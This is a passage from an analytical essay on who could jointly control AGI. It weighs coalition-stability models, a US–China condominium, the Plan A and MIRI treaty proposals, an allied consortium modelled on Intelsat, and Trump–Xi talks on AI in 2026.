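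That formula leaves out trade and copying. If members traded freely, their economies would grow more as one, and the smaller member could copy what the larger one invented. Forethought finds copying the most convincing objection to the idea that one country could outgrow the world. Most of the world's workers and factories are outside the United States, so American AI companies might earn the most by having their systems direct German workers in German factories, and the new robots would be in Germany. The weaker member of a coalition should therefore insist on trade and access to technology as well as a fixed share of the income. The stronger member could still cut these off gradually, accepting slower growth for a while to dominate later.

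Making expulsion harder protects the weaker member of a pair, but it may endanger a third member. In the next table, the powers stay at 3, 4 and 5, and only the share needed to expel someone changes.

| A group can expel the rest with more than | Member expelled |
|---|---|
| 50% of the total | none |
| 58% | the member with 5 |
| 65% | the member with 4 |
| 70% | the member with 3 |
| 80% | none |

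With a 70% threshold, the members with 4 and 5 together hold 75% of the power, so they can expel the member with 3. The stronger one then has only 56% of the remaining power, so it cannot expel its partner. At 58% and 65%, other pairs can also expel the third member without either partner then being able to expel the other. The players choose the pair with the least combined power because each of its members gets a larger share.

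If nuclear weapons kept the United States and China safe from each other, the two could more safely join in excluding smaller powers such as Britain from the coalition. The United States and the Soviet Union cooperated in a similar way on the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

### What could break up a stable coalition

Small changes in power can also undo a balance among three members. If the member with 5 in the first example grows to just over 7 while the others stay the same, it has a majority by itself and can expel them both.

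Even a weak newcomer can endanger a coalition's strongest member. Suppose a player with a power of 2 joins players with 3, 4 and 5. The three weakest now have 9 of the total 14, which is a majority. None of them has more than half of that 9, so they are safe with one another, and they expel the member with 5. Before the newcomer arrived, the members with 3 and 4 needed the strongest member to protect them from each other. The newcomer can now do this for a smaller share. The leading member of an AGI coalition would therefore have good reason to oppose admitting a middle power, even one that could never threaten it alone. It might face such a newcomer anyway if a developer published a capable open-weight model.

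Succession can have a similar effect. Egorov and Sonin retell an example from the 2008 paper in which Stalin has 20 units of power, his security chief Lavrenty Beria has 10, and Nikita Khrushchev, Georgy Malenkov and Nikolai Bulganin have 3, 4 and 5. Stalin cannot rule alone because he has less than half the total of 42. The other four could remove him together, but Beria will not help because the three weakest would then turn on him, so all five stay until Stalin dies. In June 1953, less than four months after Stalin's death, Beria's colleagues had Beria arrested, and he was shot that December.

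The economists chose these numbers after the event, so the fit is weak evidence for the model. The remaining three are stable in the model, but they did not stay together long. By the end of 1958 Khrushchev had pushed the other two out of the leadership.

The people who command a country's AGI change, even though the country itself does not die as Stalin did. A new American president might abandon a coalition that the previous one had founded, and members that had been safe only because of American power might then turn on the strongest remaining member. Even successors who wanted to keep the coalition might not feel bound by their predecessor's private assurances, as Britain learned after Roosevelt's death. And if two factions in one country both claimed its vote, the other members could recognize whichever suited them.

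A secret project changes the balance of power without the other members knowing. If two members declare powers of 60 and 40, and the threshold is 70% of their total power, the stronger member would need to hide an additional 34, a little over half of what it declared. Hiding that much in data centres alone would be hard, but a secret improvement in algorithms might be enough. The danger would also exist under a joint slowdown such as Plan A.

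Ordinary spying might not reveal such a project. One comment on the forum version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* predicts that leaks will fall sharply once AIs do the research, because no humans will know the important secrets and no human spy can join an all-AI team. A head start of years, or perhaps only months, could then let even a small country outgrow everyone else, unless others attacked it or cut off its trade. If the prediction about leaks is right, partners would need access to one another's computers, since there would be few employees to question.

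### Watching a partner who controls the information

Dictators and their allies have a similar problem. The political scientist Milan Svolik, in *Power sharing and leadership dynamics in authoritarian regimes*, models a dictator who can use his position to gain power at his allies' expense, and allies who can try to deter him by threatening a coup. The threat still restrains the ruler in what Svolik calls a contested dictatorship, but not in an established one, where he has gained too much power. The threat is evidently real, since Svolik counted 303 authoritarian rulers who lost power by irregular means between 1945 and 2002, and coups removed 205 of them.

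However, a coup is a crude response to a broken promise, and the allies may not know whether the ruler has broken one. *The Foundations of Limited Authoritarian Government* (Boix and Svolik, 2009) models a ruler who promises his allies a share of the benefits of governing. In a crisis there are no benefits to share, so when allies receive nothing, the cause may be either a crisis or theft by the ruler.

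For example, suppose a crisis occurs in 20% of years, and the ruler cheats in a tenth of the others. The allies then get nothing in 28% of years, including the 8% in which he cheats. When they get nothing, the chance that he has cheated them is 8/28, or about 29%. If they rebel every time, they will usually be attacking a ruler who hasn't cheated, but if they never rebel, he can cheat every year.

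Boix and Svolik argue that joint bodies, such as politburos and governing councils, reduce this uncertainty. Their members meet regularly, hear the same reports and follow set rules. The allies can also see when the ruler breaks those rules, for instance by no longer calling meetings, which warns them before they have lost everything.

Partners in an AGI project would also find it hard to tell whether a member was withholding results. A member that reported no progress for six months might have run into a technical problem, or it might be keeping its results to itself. Joint staff in every laboratory and shared records of how each member used its chips could help the others tell which. They would also need to see the orders each government gave its AGI, but this would be much harder to agree on because those orders would include military secrets.

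Monitoring helps only while the partners can still act on what they learn. In Boix and Svolik's model, the ruler holds a share λ of all power, and any ruling group needs at least a share κ, so the ruler has to recruit allies who together hold κ − λ. Suppose κ is 60%. A ruler with 30% needs allies who hold another 30%, and the remaining 70% is enough for others to rule without him. Once he has more than 40%, the others can no longer replace him, but he still needs some of them as allies until he reaches 60%. In that range, his allies might misread his need for them as protection.

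Boix and Svolik predict that rulers abandon joint institutions when power shifts strongly in their favour. They found support for this in data on when dictatorships had legislatures and in the history of Stalin's Politburo, which met frequently in the early 1930s but only a few times a year by the end of the decade. They also found that ruling coalitions with such institutions lasted longer and survived economic downturns better. This may be partly because allies who were already strong could both restrain a ruler and demand a legislature. An AGI council would probably work best while its members had nearly equal power, and be easiest to ignore once one member had far more than the others.

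### What the arithmetic leaves out

The 2008 model treats power like votes, so 12 always beats 10. In a war between states, 12 against 10 would be close to even odds. Expulsion is also too simple in Egorov and Sonin's version, where the survivors absorb the victim's power in proportion to their own. A country expelled from an AGI project would keep its nuclear weapons, its engineers and perhaps a copy of the AI model. Raising the threshold allows for some of this, but nobody knows whether the right figure is 60% or 90%, and the table above shows how much the outcome depends on it.

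Power is also hard to measure. An analyst would have to combine chips, algorithms, factories and nuclear weapons into one number. China might have more factories and the United States better AI, and each could sincerely believe that it had 60% of the power. Three countries that attacked a fourth because they thought it had a power of 10 would lose if it actually had 13. Historians still study how much power Stalin had. Egorov and Sonin cite two who conclude that in his last decade, even Stalin had to build temporary coalitions before he could act. This uncertainty might make governments more cautious about a purge, but it could also persuade a frightened member to strike first.

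Promises also matter more than the model assumes. Meng and Paine, in *Power Sharing and Authoritarian Stability*, argue that regimes founded by rebels tend to last because the leader shares power with military commanders who fought alongside him, and their long history together makes the bargain believable. But the leader also had to give those commanders control over troops during the fighting, so their security may depend on those troops as well as on trust. Having fought together was not enough to preserve Britain's atomic partnership with the United States.

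Breaking a promise to one partner can also alarm the others. Egorov and Sonin describe a model by the economist Roger Myerson in which a leader accepts limits on his power because his lieutenants would otherwise not trust him to reward them. They support him only while he respects those limits. Similarly, a government that cheated Britain might lose the trust of Japan and Canada. That risk would restrain the government only while it needed them.

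Many real factions coexist for years without anyone winning outright. Egorov and Sonin cite a study of ruling elites in China and sub-Saharan Africa that rejected the common view of elite politics as a winner-take-all struggle. Forethought argues that a shared ideology such as democracy might hold a bloc together, because no subgroup could easily find an equally inspiring reason to leave the others out. But ideological allies have often found such reasons. The Left Socialist Revolutionaries, another socialist party, governed Russia with the Bolsheviks for only about three months before they left over the peace treaty with Germany.

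AGI might remove one of the strongest protections against a purge, the need for many people to carry it out. To attack an ally today, a government needs officers, intelligence staff and technicians, any of whom might refuse or warn the victim. If obedient AGIs did this work, a handful of officials could plan and launch the attack. In the model, this would lower the threshold for expelling a partner. If it fell from 70% to 55%, a member with 60% could expel its partner without growing first.

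AGI could also help a small group seize power inside one member country and take over that country's share of the coalition. Forethought notes that such a group could use obedient AIs to run the government and the economy, and could then keep technology from rivals more effectively than a country of competing companies would. AI might also help members make binding commitments never to split, but Forethought finds a shared ideology a more convincing reason for them to stay together. If a government relies on its partner's engineers to refuse an order to cut it off, it should secure its own computers before AGI makes those engineers unnecessary.

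## A US–China condominium

The United States and China are the pair of rivals most likely to share control of AGI. They have the leading AI companies, and their partnership might last longer than most because neither could force the other out without risking nuclear war. It is less clear how much they would share.

The loosest arrangement would give each government a veto over training the most capable new models. American and Chinese companies would keep their own systems, but none could train one above an agreed size unless both governments consented. In the closest arrangement, the two governments would build a single AGI and command it together. Similarly, from 1959 to 1963, the Thor missiles in eastern England could be launched only if a British officer and an American officer each turned a key.

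A two-key system suits a missile, which has one job, but an AGI would carry out millions of tasks a day. The partners would have to agree on standing permissions and use their keys only for unusual orders. They would also have to decide what the AGI did when they disagreed. If it stopped work, a partner that gained from delay could win most arguments by refusing to answer. If it continued with its last approved orders, a partner that liked those orders would have no reason to revise them. A third party could break ties, as in the New Hebrides, where Britain and France set up a joint court with one British judge, one French judge and a president appointed by the king of Spain. But it is hard to think of a country that Washington and Beijing would both trust with the deciding vote on AGI.

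The two governments could also keep separate AGIs and act together only against newcomers, as Herd hopes the first controllers will. That would be easier to agree on than joint command, but each government would remain as exposed to the other as before.

### Plan A

*AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026, describes a deal between the United States and China in great detail. The AI Futures Project, which published it, calls it "a recommendation, not a prediction". In the scenario, the deal delays superintelligence until 2040, when it would otherwise have arrived in 2030. According to Rodriguez and Cox, the scenario's authors give something like Plan A a 5–20% chance of happening, and one of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, sees about a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if it does.

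The deal begins as an emergency measure. Each country declares its AI computing infrastructure, companies everywhere stop training new models, and inspectors check that the data centres run only existing ones. After long negotiations, training resumes under permanent rules, and a body called the Consortium decides which methods are too dangerous to use.

The most important rule is total research transparency. As *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* summarises it, data centres that train frontier models must publish their architectures, training methods and safety techniques, while those that serve customers can stay private. Companies keep their model weights secret, because a hidden project could use published weights to start its own intelligence explosion. The Consortium tries to get most new capability from more computing power, because better algorithms spread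 easily and chips are much easier for governments to count.

Under Plan A, several companies in several countries reach similar levels of capability. The American share of the world's AI computing power falls from about 80% before the deal to 35% by 2040, while China's rises from 8% to 20% and other countries' from 12% to 45%. Plan A therefore places many projects under joint restraint, with no single owner. It relies on rivals of similar strength to prevent any one of them from dominating, and it would increase the number of parties controlling AGI.

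The two governments also make the new computing power easy to destroy. The United States builds its new data centres in Mongolia, within easy reach of Chinese forces, and China builds its own in Canada. American chips keep running only while China sends them encrypted "continue" messages, and Chinese chips need such messages from the United States. If either country catches the other cheating, it can stop the messages and bomb the data centres. The scenario's name for this arrangement is Mutually Assured Compute Destruction. Each country also keeps some chips in storage, out of its rival's reach.

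One reader of the announcement proposed a more exclusive arrangement, in which American and Chinese officials would work inside each other's laboratories but only researchers with security clearances would learn about advanced methods. Another reader pointed out that if someone discovered a very efficient way to build superintelligence, both governments would know about it, and either could use it secretly. The deal would survive only if each government refused to run such a system, even though its rival might already be running one. A Plan A author also objected that secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. Keeping the best methods to themselves would give the two governments more power over everyone else but also more reason to fear each other.

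### A treaty to stop superintelligence

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, published a draft agreement in November 2025 for a coalition led by the United States and China. MIRI expects superintelligence to kill everyone if people build it before they know how to control it. The coalition would therefore stop everyone, including its own members, from building it until they could do so safely.

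The draft bans training runs above 10^24 operations, a limit that many existing models already exceed. It requires owners of even fairly small clusters of advanced chips to put the chips where inspectors can monitor them. It also outlaws research that would bring superintelligence closer or make violations harder to detect, though people could keep using existing AI. MIRI accepts that the agreement would be costly for industry and financial markets, and that governments do not yet have the political will to sign it.

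Plan A includes a version of this long halt, Plan S, as a serious alternative. In the comments on the announcement, one author says Plan S might even be better than Plan A. The main objection to Plan S in the paper is that even a well-run halt could plausibly collapse within about a decade and lead to another race, possibly in worse conditions. Plan A therefore uses the delay to build more capable AI under supervision and have it help with safety research.

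MIRI's coalition would look more like a condominium to outsiders than to its members. Washington and Beijing would give up superintelligence themselves, so neither would have a new system to command. But the draft allows members to act against a country that stays outside and continues dangerous work, using sabotage or force as a last resort. As the two strongest members, they would do most of the enforcement and decide whose chips looked suspicious, which would give them a great deal of shared power even if neither had an AGI.

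A halt would appeal to governments that fear each other more than they fear AI, because a rival cannot misuse an AGI that it does not have. But it would leave the United States with most of the world's advanced chips, so China would start the next race far behind if the agreement collapsed. China would therefore have good reason to insist on limits to the number of chips as well as to their use.

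### The dry tinder objection

Plan A slows software progress from about 2030, but companies keep adding chips. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* calculates that the world's AI computing power would grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase would make an intelligence explosion about five times faster. If the deal broke down in 2033, an explosion that would otherwise have taken a year would therefore take about two weeks. In 2040, it would take less than a day.

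Banned methods would also accumulate in companies' published research, so a government or company that decided to cheat could use years' worth of them at once. Forethought thinks a single secret project might reach superintelligence within a week and gain a decisive strategic advantage. More companies and countries could attempt this each year, and any of them might do it out of fear that another was about to.

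The AI Futures Project knew about the problem before publication, and its reply is Mutually Assured Compute Destruction. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote the scenario, grants that the extra data centres make verification failures more harmful and would speed up AI research if the deal collapsed while they were still standing. He defends them only if rapid growth has large benefits, such as keeping legitimate projects ahead of hidden ones, and if both verification and the destruction of compute are reliable.

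Forethought doubts that threatening to destroy a cheater's data centres would be enough to enforce the agreement. Detection might take several days, by which time the intelligence explosion could be over, or the cheater could have copied its model weights elsewhere. The cheater could also have disabled the shutdown mechanism in its chips and prepared to defend the buildings. The threat also works best between two countries, and Plan A deliberately adds more. Once Europe had caught up, it might put some data centres within reach of the United States and others within reach of China. The United States would then depend on China to destroy some of Europe's computers, and China and Europe could plot together.

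Forethought worries most that the victim of cheating would choose not to retaliate. If the United States cheated and China destroyed American data centres, the United States would destroy China's in return. To prevent quick rebuilding, the two would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then would make up most of the physical economy. Nuclear deterrence works because each side fears the other's response, but here the same fear would discourage China from punishing an American violation.

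The scenario's figures strengthen this objection. Suppose each country's chance of winning a race equals its share of their combined computing power. If the United States cheated in 2040 and China raced instead of retaliating, China would have a 36% chance. If the two destroyed each other's data centres, they would fall back on their stored chips, which are still in the old ratio of 80 to 8 in America's favour, and China's chance would drop to 9%. A Chinese government that cared only about winning would therefore retaliate only if a race at full speed cut humanity's chance of keeping control of AI to less than a quarter of what it would be in a slower race. If it thought losing to the United States was half as good as winning, a cut of a fifth would be enough. A government's threat to retaliate therefore becomes less believable as its fear of a rival's victory grows.

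If AGIs reliably follow instructions, neither race would threaten human control, and by this calculation China would never retaliate. Plan A's main deterrent therefore depends on both governments believing that AI itself might take over. It would do little to deter two governments that trusted their own AGIs and feared only each other.

The United States would be in the opposite position. Mutual destruction would raise its chance of winning from 64% to 91%, so, setting aside the enormous economic cost, its threat to punish China would be believable. It might even be tempted to invent a Chinese violation. A fairer version of the deal would let China store more chips before it signed, but that would make the plan much harder to sell in Washington.

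Forethought has a different worry about China, which is that even after mutual destruction it would keep the published algorithms and most likely the latest chip technology, and it already has more industry than the United States. Forethought thinks that if China then won a race, the likely result would be a single global dictator. A plan that brings China closer to equality carries this risk. But a weaker partner that expects to stay weak has little reason to sign, so Beijing would probably agree only to a plan that carries much of the risk that worries Forethought.

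Forethought still finds the basic logic of Plan A sound, but leans towards the opposite design, in which governments stop adding chips and let software improve slowly. This would leave fewer chips that could fuel rapid AI progress. Governments could also add chips later if the approach failed, whereas nobody would want to demolish thousands of finished data centres. But better software can leak to hidden projects, and larger models are probably safer than smaller ones that reason in a form humans cannot read. Forethought does not claim to know which design is safer, and suspects that the AI Futures Project does not know either.

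### Deadlock and cheating

Plan A gives much more detail about how governments would observe dangerous research than about how they would settle a dispute over it. *Total research transparency would be nice* describes transparency as the main way the regime would decide on rules. Each side would see what the other was doing and could object, in which case, the AI Futures Project writes, "we'll talk about it and perhaps agree to ban it."

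This would work well when both governments could see that a method was dangerous, but badly when a risky method helped one side more than the other. Suppose an American company discovers a training technique that suits American chips, and China calls it unsafe. If companies may use any method until both governments ban it, the US can protect the technique by refusing to agree. If they may use only methods that both have approved, China can block American progress in the name of caution. Scientific openness would help outsiders judge which government was being honest, but it would not give either government a reason to back down. The two would need to agree in advance which rule applied and how long a dispute could last.

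Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, doubts that the governments would make such a bargain or keep it. Even if inspectors can find a large data centre, politicians may still disagree about what to do with it. Friedman also thinks that exposed data centres could make a crisis worse. Submarines carrying nuclear missiles can survive a first strike, so their owner can wait, whereas a government with most of its computing power in data centres within its rival's reach might feel that it had to use that power before losing it. It could seize those data centres, sabotage its rival's or respond too quickly to a false alarm.

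A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog argued that China would gain by signing the deal and cheating, because the agreement would slow the Americans down even if China's secret project failed. The AI Futures Project puts the chance that a secret project would win at less than 10%, and concludes that it would not be worth trying. The low probability alone does not justify that conclusion, because a government with little to lose might gamble on a 10% chance of dominating the world.

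Here too, China's losses from cheating would depend on retaliation. Suppose, very crudely, that China values each outcome by its share of the world's computing power. If it keeps the deal, it has 20%. If it cheats, it has a 10% chance of getting everything and a 90% chance of keeping only its stored chips, which are 8% of the total. Cheating is then worth about 17%, slightly less than keeping the deal. But if China expected to keep its 20% even when caught, cheating would be worth 28%.

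The AI Futures Project generally answers such worries by saying that the present situation is worse, since the leading companies already do their most advanced research in secret. This is a fair defence of trying Plan A, but it does not show that both governments would keep to it after the first suspicious incident, when each would also be comparing the plan with the race it thought it could win.

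### What Washington and Beijing have done

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times between May and November 2026. At the first meeting, in Beijing, they agreed to build "a constructive relationship of strategic stability". Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, found that the phrase meant different things in the two capitals. Washington mainly publicized deals, while Beijing promoted a doctrine. In its *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the visit, the White House based the relationship on "fairness and reciprocity". By November, Beijing had accepted those words and added one of its own, making the phrase "respect, fairness and reciprocity".

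Scholars at Fudan University (2026) thought the May meeting had helped move AI into a more pragmatic strategic dialogue, and called the long-term prospects for cooperation promising. But Asia Times (2026) reported that other Chinese commentators thought Washington had asked for AI talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand, and that they expected tighter American controls on Chinese AI. A government that believes its rival is negotiating from weakness may prefer to wait for better terms, as Stalin did in 1946.

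Xi visited Washington in September. On the day of the talks, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026), Trump said he wanted to leave superintelligence "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. The two governments nevertheless set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with another exchange due by November, and agreed to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Their official texts, which ChinaTechNews quotes in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are almost identical, but Beijing calls the dialogue an AI Dialogue and Washington calls it a Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue. Trump prefers to call AI in general "super intelligence", so the American name does not mean that the two governments are negotiating about machines that surpass humans.

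Xi said in Washington that the two countries compete in AI but have even more reasons to cooperate. He urged them to use their respective strengths instead of guarding against each other, according to Xinhua's *Xi-Trump summit provides new strategic guidance for China-U.S. ties* (2026). For Beijing, this would in practice mean looser American chip controls, which are one of the main ways the United States guards against China.

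Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, described the dialogue's aims on 10 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to share good practices for testing advanced models before release and to warn each other directly of serious incidents. He also said they should have no illusions about their differences. Six days later, the Commerce Department moved to further restrict China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in foreign data centres that Chinese customers can rent.

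Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Afterwards, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. This was broader than Xi's November 2024 commitment with President Biden, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent refers first to any military decision and then only to "major" actions and operations. A quiet cyberattack on a rival's data centre might not count as major. If the commitment covers bombing, it would rule out a Forethought suggestion for Plan A to let reliable AI systems bomb a cheater's data centres without human approval.

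The official Chinese account does not mention a military agreement, which would make it easy for China to deny one later. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says the two countries should coordinate against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, but the only joint commitment it reports is to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole.

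In the longer Chinese-language account, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* ("Xi Jinping meets US President Trump"; Yang and Wang, 2026), Trump says that both countries are very powerful and should jointly lead and promote world peace and stability, which comes closer to the language of a condominium. He also lists superintelligence, after farm products and energy, among the areas for more cooperation.

Trump's other remarks that day were less encouraging. He told NBC it would be good to have "at least minimum guardrails" for AI, but that he and Xi had not discussed what the minimum was. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) also reports him saying he opposed strong regulation of superintelligence and would not allow it. Xi, by contrast, called for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety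 cooperation* (2026). Both probably want to avoid an accident, but Xi has more to gain from rules because they might slow the country that is ahead.

The next opportunity is the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where Trump and Xi expect to meet for the fourth time this year. They also have to settle tariff cuts and a trade truce there.

The United States and China are still very far from a condominium. Neither government can inspect the other's data centres, delay a training run or stop a single chip, and nobody has proposed a joint AGI in the official talks. The incident channel resembles the hotline that Washington and Moscow agreed on in June 1963, nine years before their first treaty limiting nuclear missiles. The channel could prevent a war caused by a misunderstanding, and a deal like Plan A would need something similar for false alarms. But Plan A would more than double China's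 share of the world's computing power, and American policy is to keep that share down. Bessent says that an American lead is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. A government that holds this view might accept a few common rules but has no reason to accept China as an equal partner.

| | Who trains frontier AI | What one government can stop the other from doing |
|---|---|---|
| Joint project | Both governments together | Giving the shared AGI any major order |
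| Plan A | Companies in several countries | Running new data centres after a violation |
| MIRI's draft | Nobody | Training above a fixed limit |
| Agreements by early December 2026 | Each country's own companies | Nothing |

### The states left out

Even the appearance of rule by two can alarm allies. In June 1973 the United States and the Soviet Union promised to consult each other urgently if any crisis, including one between other countries, threatened to cause a nuclear war. A British diplomat, Thomas Brimelow, had secretly helped the Americans draft the agreement, partly to remove anything that looked like a superpower alliance, but the French foreign minister, Michel Jobert, still complained of a condominium. That October, during a war in the Middle East, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev proposed sending American and Soviet troops there together, and warned that he might otherwise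 send his own. The United States refused and put its forces on alert, so the partnership that had worried France broke down in its first serious crisis.

An AI deal would give allies more to worry about. Plan A would put Chinese data centres in Canada, where American forces would have to attack them if the deal failed and Chinese forces might defend them. Friedman complains that the scenario treats Canada and Mongolia as convenient locations instead of sovereign countries. Both would receive money, jobs and a share in the new AI economy, but a Canadian government might reasonably ask for a vote as well, and could refuse to host the data centres if Washington said no.

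The most advanced chips depend on Dutch machines and Taiwanese factories, and the computers that use them need South Korean memory, so these allies could slow the supply or demand a place in the deal. They depend on American protection, so they would probably give in to a joint demand from Washington and Beijing, but they might first help one another, or Japan and Germany, to build an independent AGI. Taiwan would have the most to fear, because Beijing could ask for American concessions over the island in return for restraint on AI. At the Shenzhen meeting, Trump said that the United States did not support Taiwanese independence, and Xi told him to "do the right thing" on the issue.

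Russia is well behind in AI, but it has enough nuclear weapons to destroy any data centre in Canada or Mongolia, and it might threaten them rather than live under two superior AGIs. The easiest response would be to let Russia join the partnership, with less control than the others but a guaranteed share of the benefits. After Shenzhen, Trump spoke confidently about a three-way meeting with Xi and Vladimir Putin. He did not say it would cover AI, but inviting Russia would show how quickly a partnership of two could become one of three, in which the weakest member would have less protection.

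Poorer countries could not stop a condominium, but until one existed they could play China and the United States off against each other. In July 2026 China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, most of them in the Global South. These countries might lose their bargaining power if Beijing and Washington agreed on who could have advanced AI and on what terms. Such a deal would be awkward for China, which has long presented itself as the champion of poorer countries. When the superpowers excluded it in the 1960s, it denounced their nuclear treaties, and it did not join the Non-Proliferation Treaty until 1992. In 2009 its prime minister, Wen Jiabao, called the idea that China and the United States could run the world together "baseless and wrong".

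Trump has fewer such inhibitions. Before he met Xi in South Korea in October 2025, he announced that "the G2" was about to convene. Patrick (2026), in *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'*, cites sources who say the Trump administration has hollowed out the G20's agenda and sees the summit mainly as a setting for the two leaders to meet. The other governments in Miami will have little influence over what Trump and Xi say to each other about AI. They would have more influence if the two leaders tried to enforce an agreement, because inspectors would need access to data centres in their territory and both powers would need their help to find smuggled chips.

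## A consortium of allies

Allies that fear a deal between Washington and Beijing could try to join the American project first. In an allied consortium, countries such as Japan or the Netherlands would own part of a US-led AGI project and vote on some of its decisions, in return for money, chips or researchers. China would stay outside, at least at the start. The members would have to keep far enough ahead of China to be safe from it, and offer other countries enough to persuade them not to build rival systems.

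### The entente and its critics

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), an early plan of this kind, proposed putting all AGI development in one multinational facility and imposing a moratorium on everyone else, in order to prevent a catastrophe rather than to defeat a rival.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed a more competitive coalition in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. His coalition of democracies would secure its supply chain, scale up quickly and delay its adversaries' access to chips. It would use its lead to gain military superiority, while sharing the benefits of AI with any country that supported it. The remaining adversaries would become increasingly isolated, until they were better off giving up the contest and accepting the benefits too. Amodei calls this an "entente", a diplomatic term for a friendly understanding between states.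 He thinks that at best it might lead to an "eternal 1991", with democracies as far ahead as they were when the Soviet Union collapsed.

Amodei leaves open who in the coalition would command the AI. *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* (Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2024) urges the United States to work with allies to secure a democratic advantage in frontier AI, but also leaves this question open.

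The physicist Max Tegmark replied to Amodei in *The Hopium Wars* that an entente would still be a race, because China would speed up in response and both sides would neglect safety. The winner of an arms race ends up better off than the loser, but Tegmark calls this one a "suicide race" because the winner would build a machine that nobody could control. He would let companies develop AI tools that people can control, and hold back AGI until its developers could give quantitative guarantees of safety. Instead of forming an alliance against China, the United States would adopt such standards alongside China, and the two countries would then together press the rest of the world to follow.

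If AGI follows instructions, the race does have a winner, and Tegmark's main objection fails. His prediction about China still holds, and may even be more likely to come true, because an obedient AGI would be a more useful weapon for a rival than one that might turn on its owner. Amodei's offer also has a commitment problem, because once China had given up competing, it could do little if the coalition stopped sharing the benefits. If China foresaw this, it might prefer to sabotage the coalition's data centres while it still could.

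The coalition could also endanger its own citizens, a problem Amodei took up in a second essay in January 2026. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*, he wants democracies to use AI only in ways that do not make them more like their autocratic adversaries. Someone would need the power to enforce that rule.

### Intelsat for AGI

In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill describes in detail how allies could own and govern an AGI together. He expects many of the specifics to be wrong, and gives them so that others can criticise them.

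The project would have nine founding members. Five of them, the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, already share intelligence as the Five Eyes. The other four, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, are essential to the supply of chips. Taiwan is also essential, but MacAskill leaves it out because including it might keep China from joining later. Taiwan could still invest under the name Chinese Taipei.

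The United States would hold 52% of the equity, and the other eight founders would hold a total of 15%, or slightly less than 2% each on average. Another 10% would go to countries in good standing, meaning those that neither train frontier models without permission nor attack members. These countries would split half of the 10% equally and the other half based on population. If 160 countries qualified, each would get about 0.03% from the equal split. The project would sell the remaining 23% in stages to other governments, companies and individuals.

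Members would need the project's approval to train any model using more than 10^27 operations. Countries in good standing would get access to some of the project's models and a promise that the project would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Other countries would lose AI-related trade. The project would hire one or more companies, such as OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than they would otherwise attempt. MacAskill accepts that this would bring AGI sooner. He hopes that a large enough lead would let the project slow down at the most dangerous point.

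Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) describes a plan in which the United States would run the project from day to day and allies would have a say in only a few important decisions. The series presents this arrangement as its central idea because it should make the plan more acceptable in Washington and less likely to get stuck in bureaucracy.

MacAskill also expects a coalition of democracies to be less likely than a single democracy to become a dictatorship. Its members would fear one another and insist on checks. One democratic leader might want to be a dictator, but the median leader probably would not. Suppose each of the nine leaders independently has a 10% chance of wanting dictatorial power. If they had equal votes, the chance that a majority wanted it would be less than one in a thousand. But an American president with 52% of the votes could win any ordinary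 vote alone, so the chance that the deciding leader wanted to be a dictator would be 10%. The protection therefore depends almost entirely on which decisions need the allies' consent.

### How Washington shared its satellites

The United States could have built the original Intelsat, the satellite network on which MacAskill models his plan, without partners. Forethought found that allies put no substantial pressure on it to share. The United States brought in partners because it wanted a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union in developing countries, and because it wanted to stop the telephone company AT&T from building a network that served only rich countries. European governments considered threatening to build a rival system, but realised they lacked the technology and bargained together for the best terms they could get.

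They signed an interim agreement in August 1964. The copy held by Britain's foreign ministry, the FCDO (1966), lists each member's quota, which set its share of the costs. The United States had 61%, Britain 8.4%, France and West Germany 6.1% each, Canada 3.75%, Australia 2.75% and Japan 2%. Several smaller European countries held most of the rest.

Each member's votes equalled its quota. The governing committee was supposed to seek unanimity and usually achieved it. If it failed, a simple majority could settle routine matters, so the United States could decide them alone. For fourteen kinds of important decision, including budgets and the choice of satellite, the text in the Philippine Supreme Court E-Library (1964) requires the largest member's votes plus at least 12.5 more. Canada, Australia and Japan had 8.5 votes between them, so even with their support the United States needed European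 votes. On some of these matters, the extra votes required fell to 8.5 if the committee had not agreed within sixty days. The Europeans could therefore delay a launch or a contract, but could not block it permanently if the other three allies sided with the United States.

New members could dilute the founders' quotas by at most 17%, which kept the American share above 50%. The allies accepted these terms partly because they were temporary and everyone expected the American lead in satellites to shrink. The permanent terms that took effect in 1973 capped the American vote at 40%. An ally that accepted a small share of an AGI project for the same reason would be taking a much bigger risk, because the American lead might be larger by the time it renegotiated.

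Intelsat also did not share the technology that mattered most to the military. Members could freely use inventions made under its contracts, except those relating to rockets, which could also launch nuclear weapons. This let the United States share the satellites while keeping the launchers to itself. It could not separate an AGI's civilian and military uses as easily, because the same system that designs drugs for the members could also plan a cyberattack on them.

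### Counting the votes

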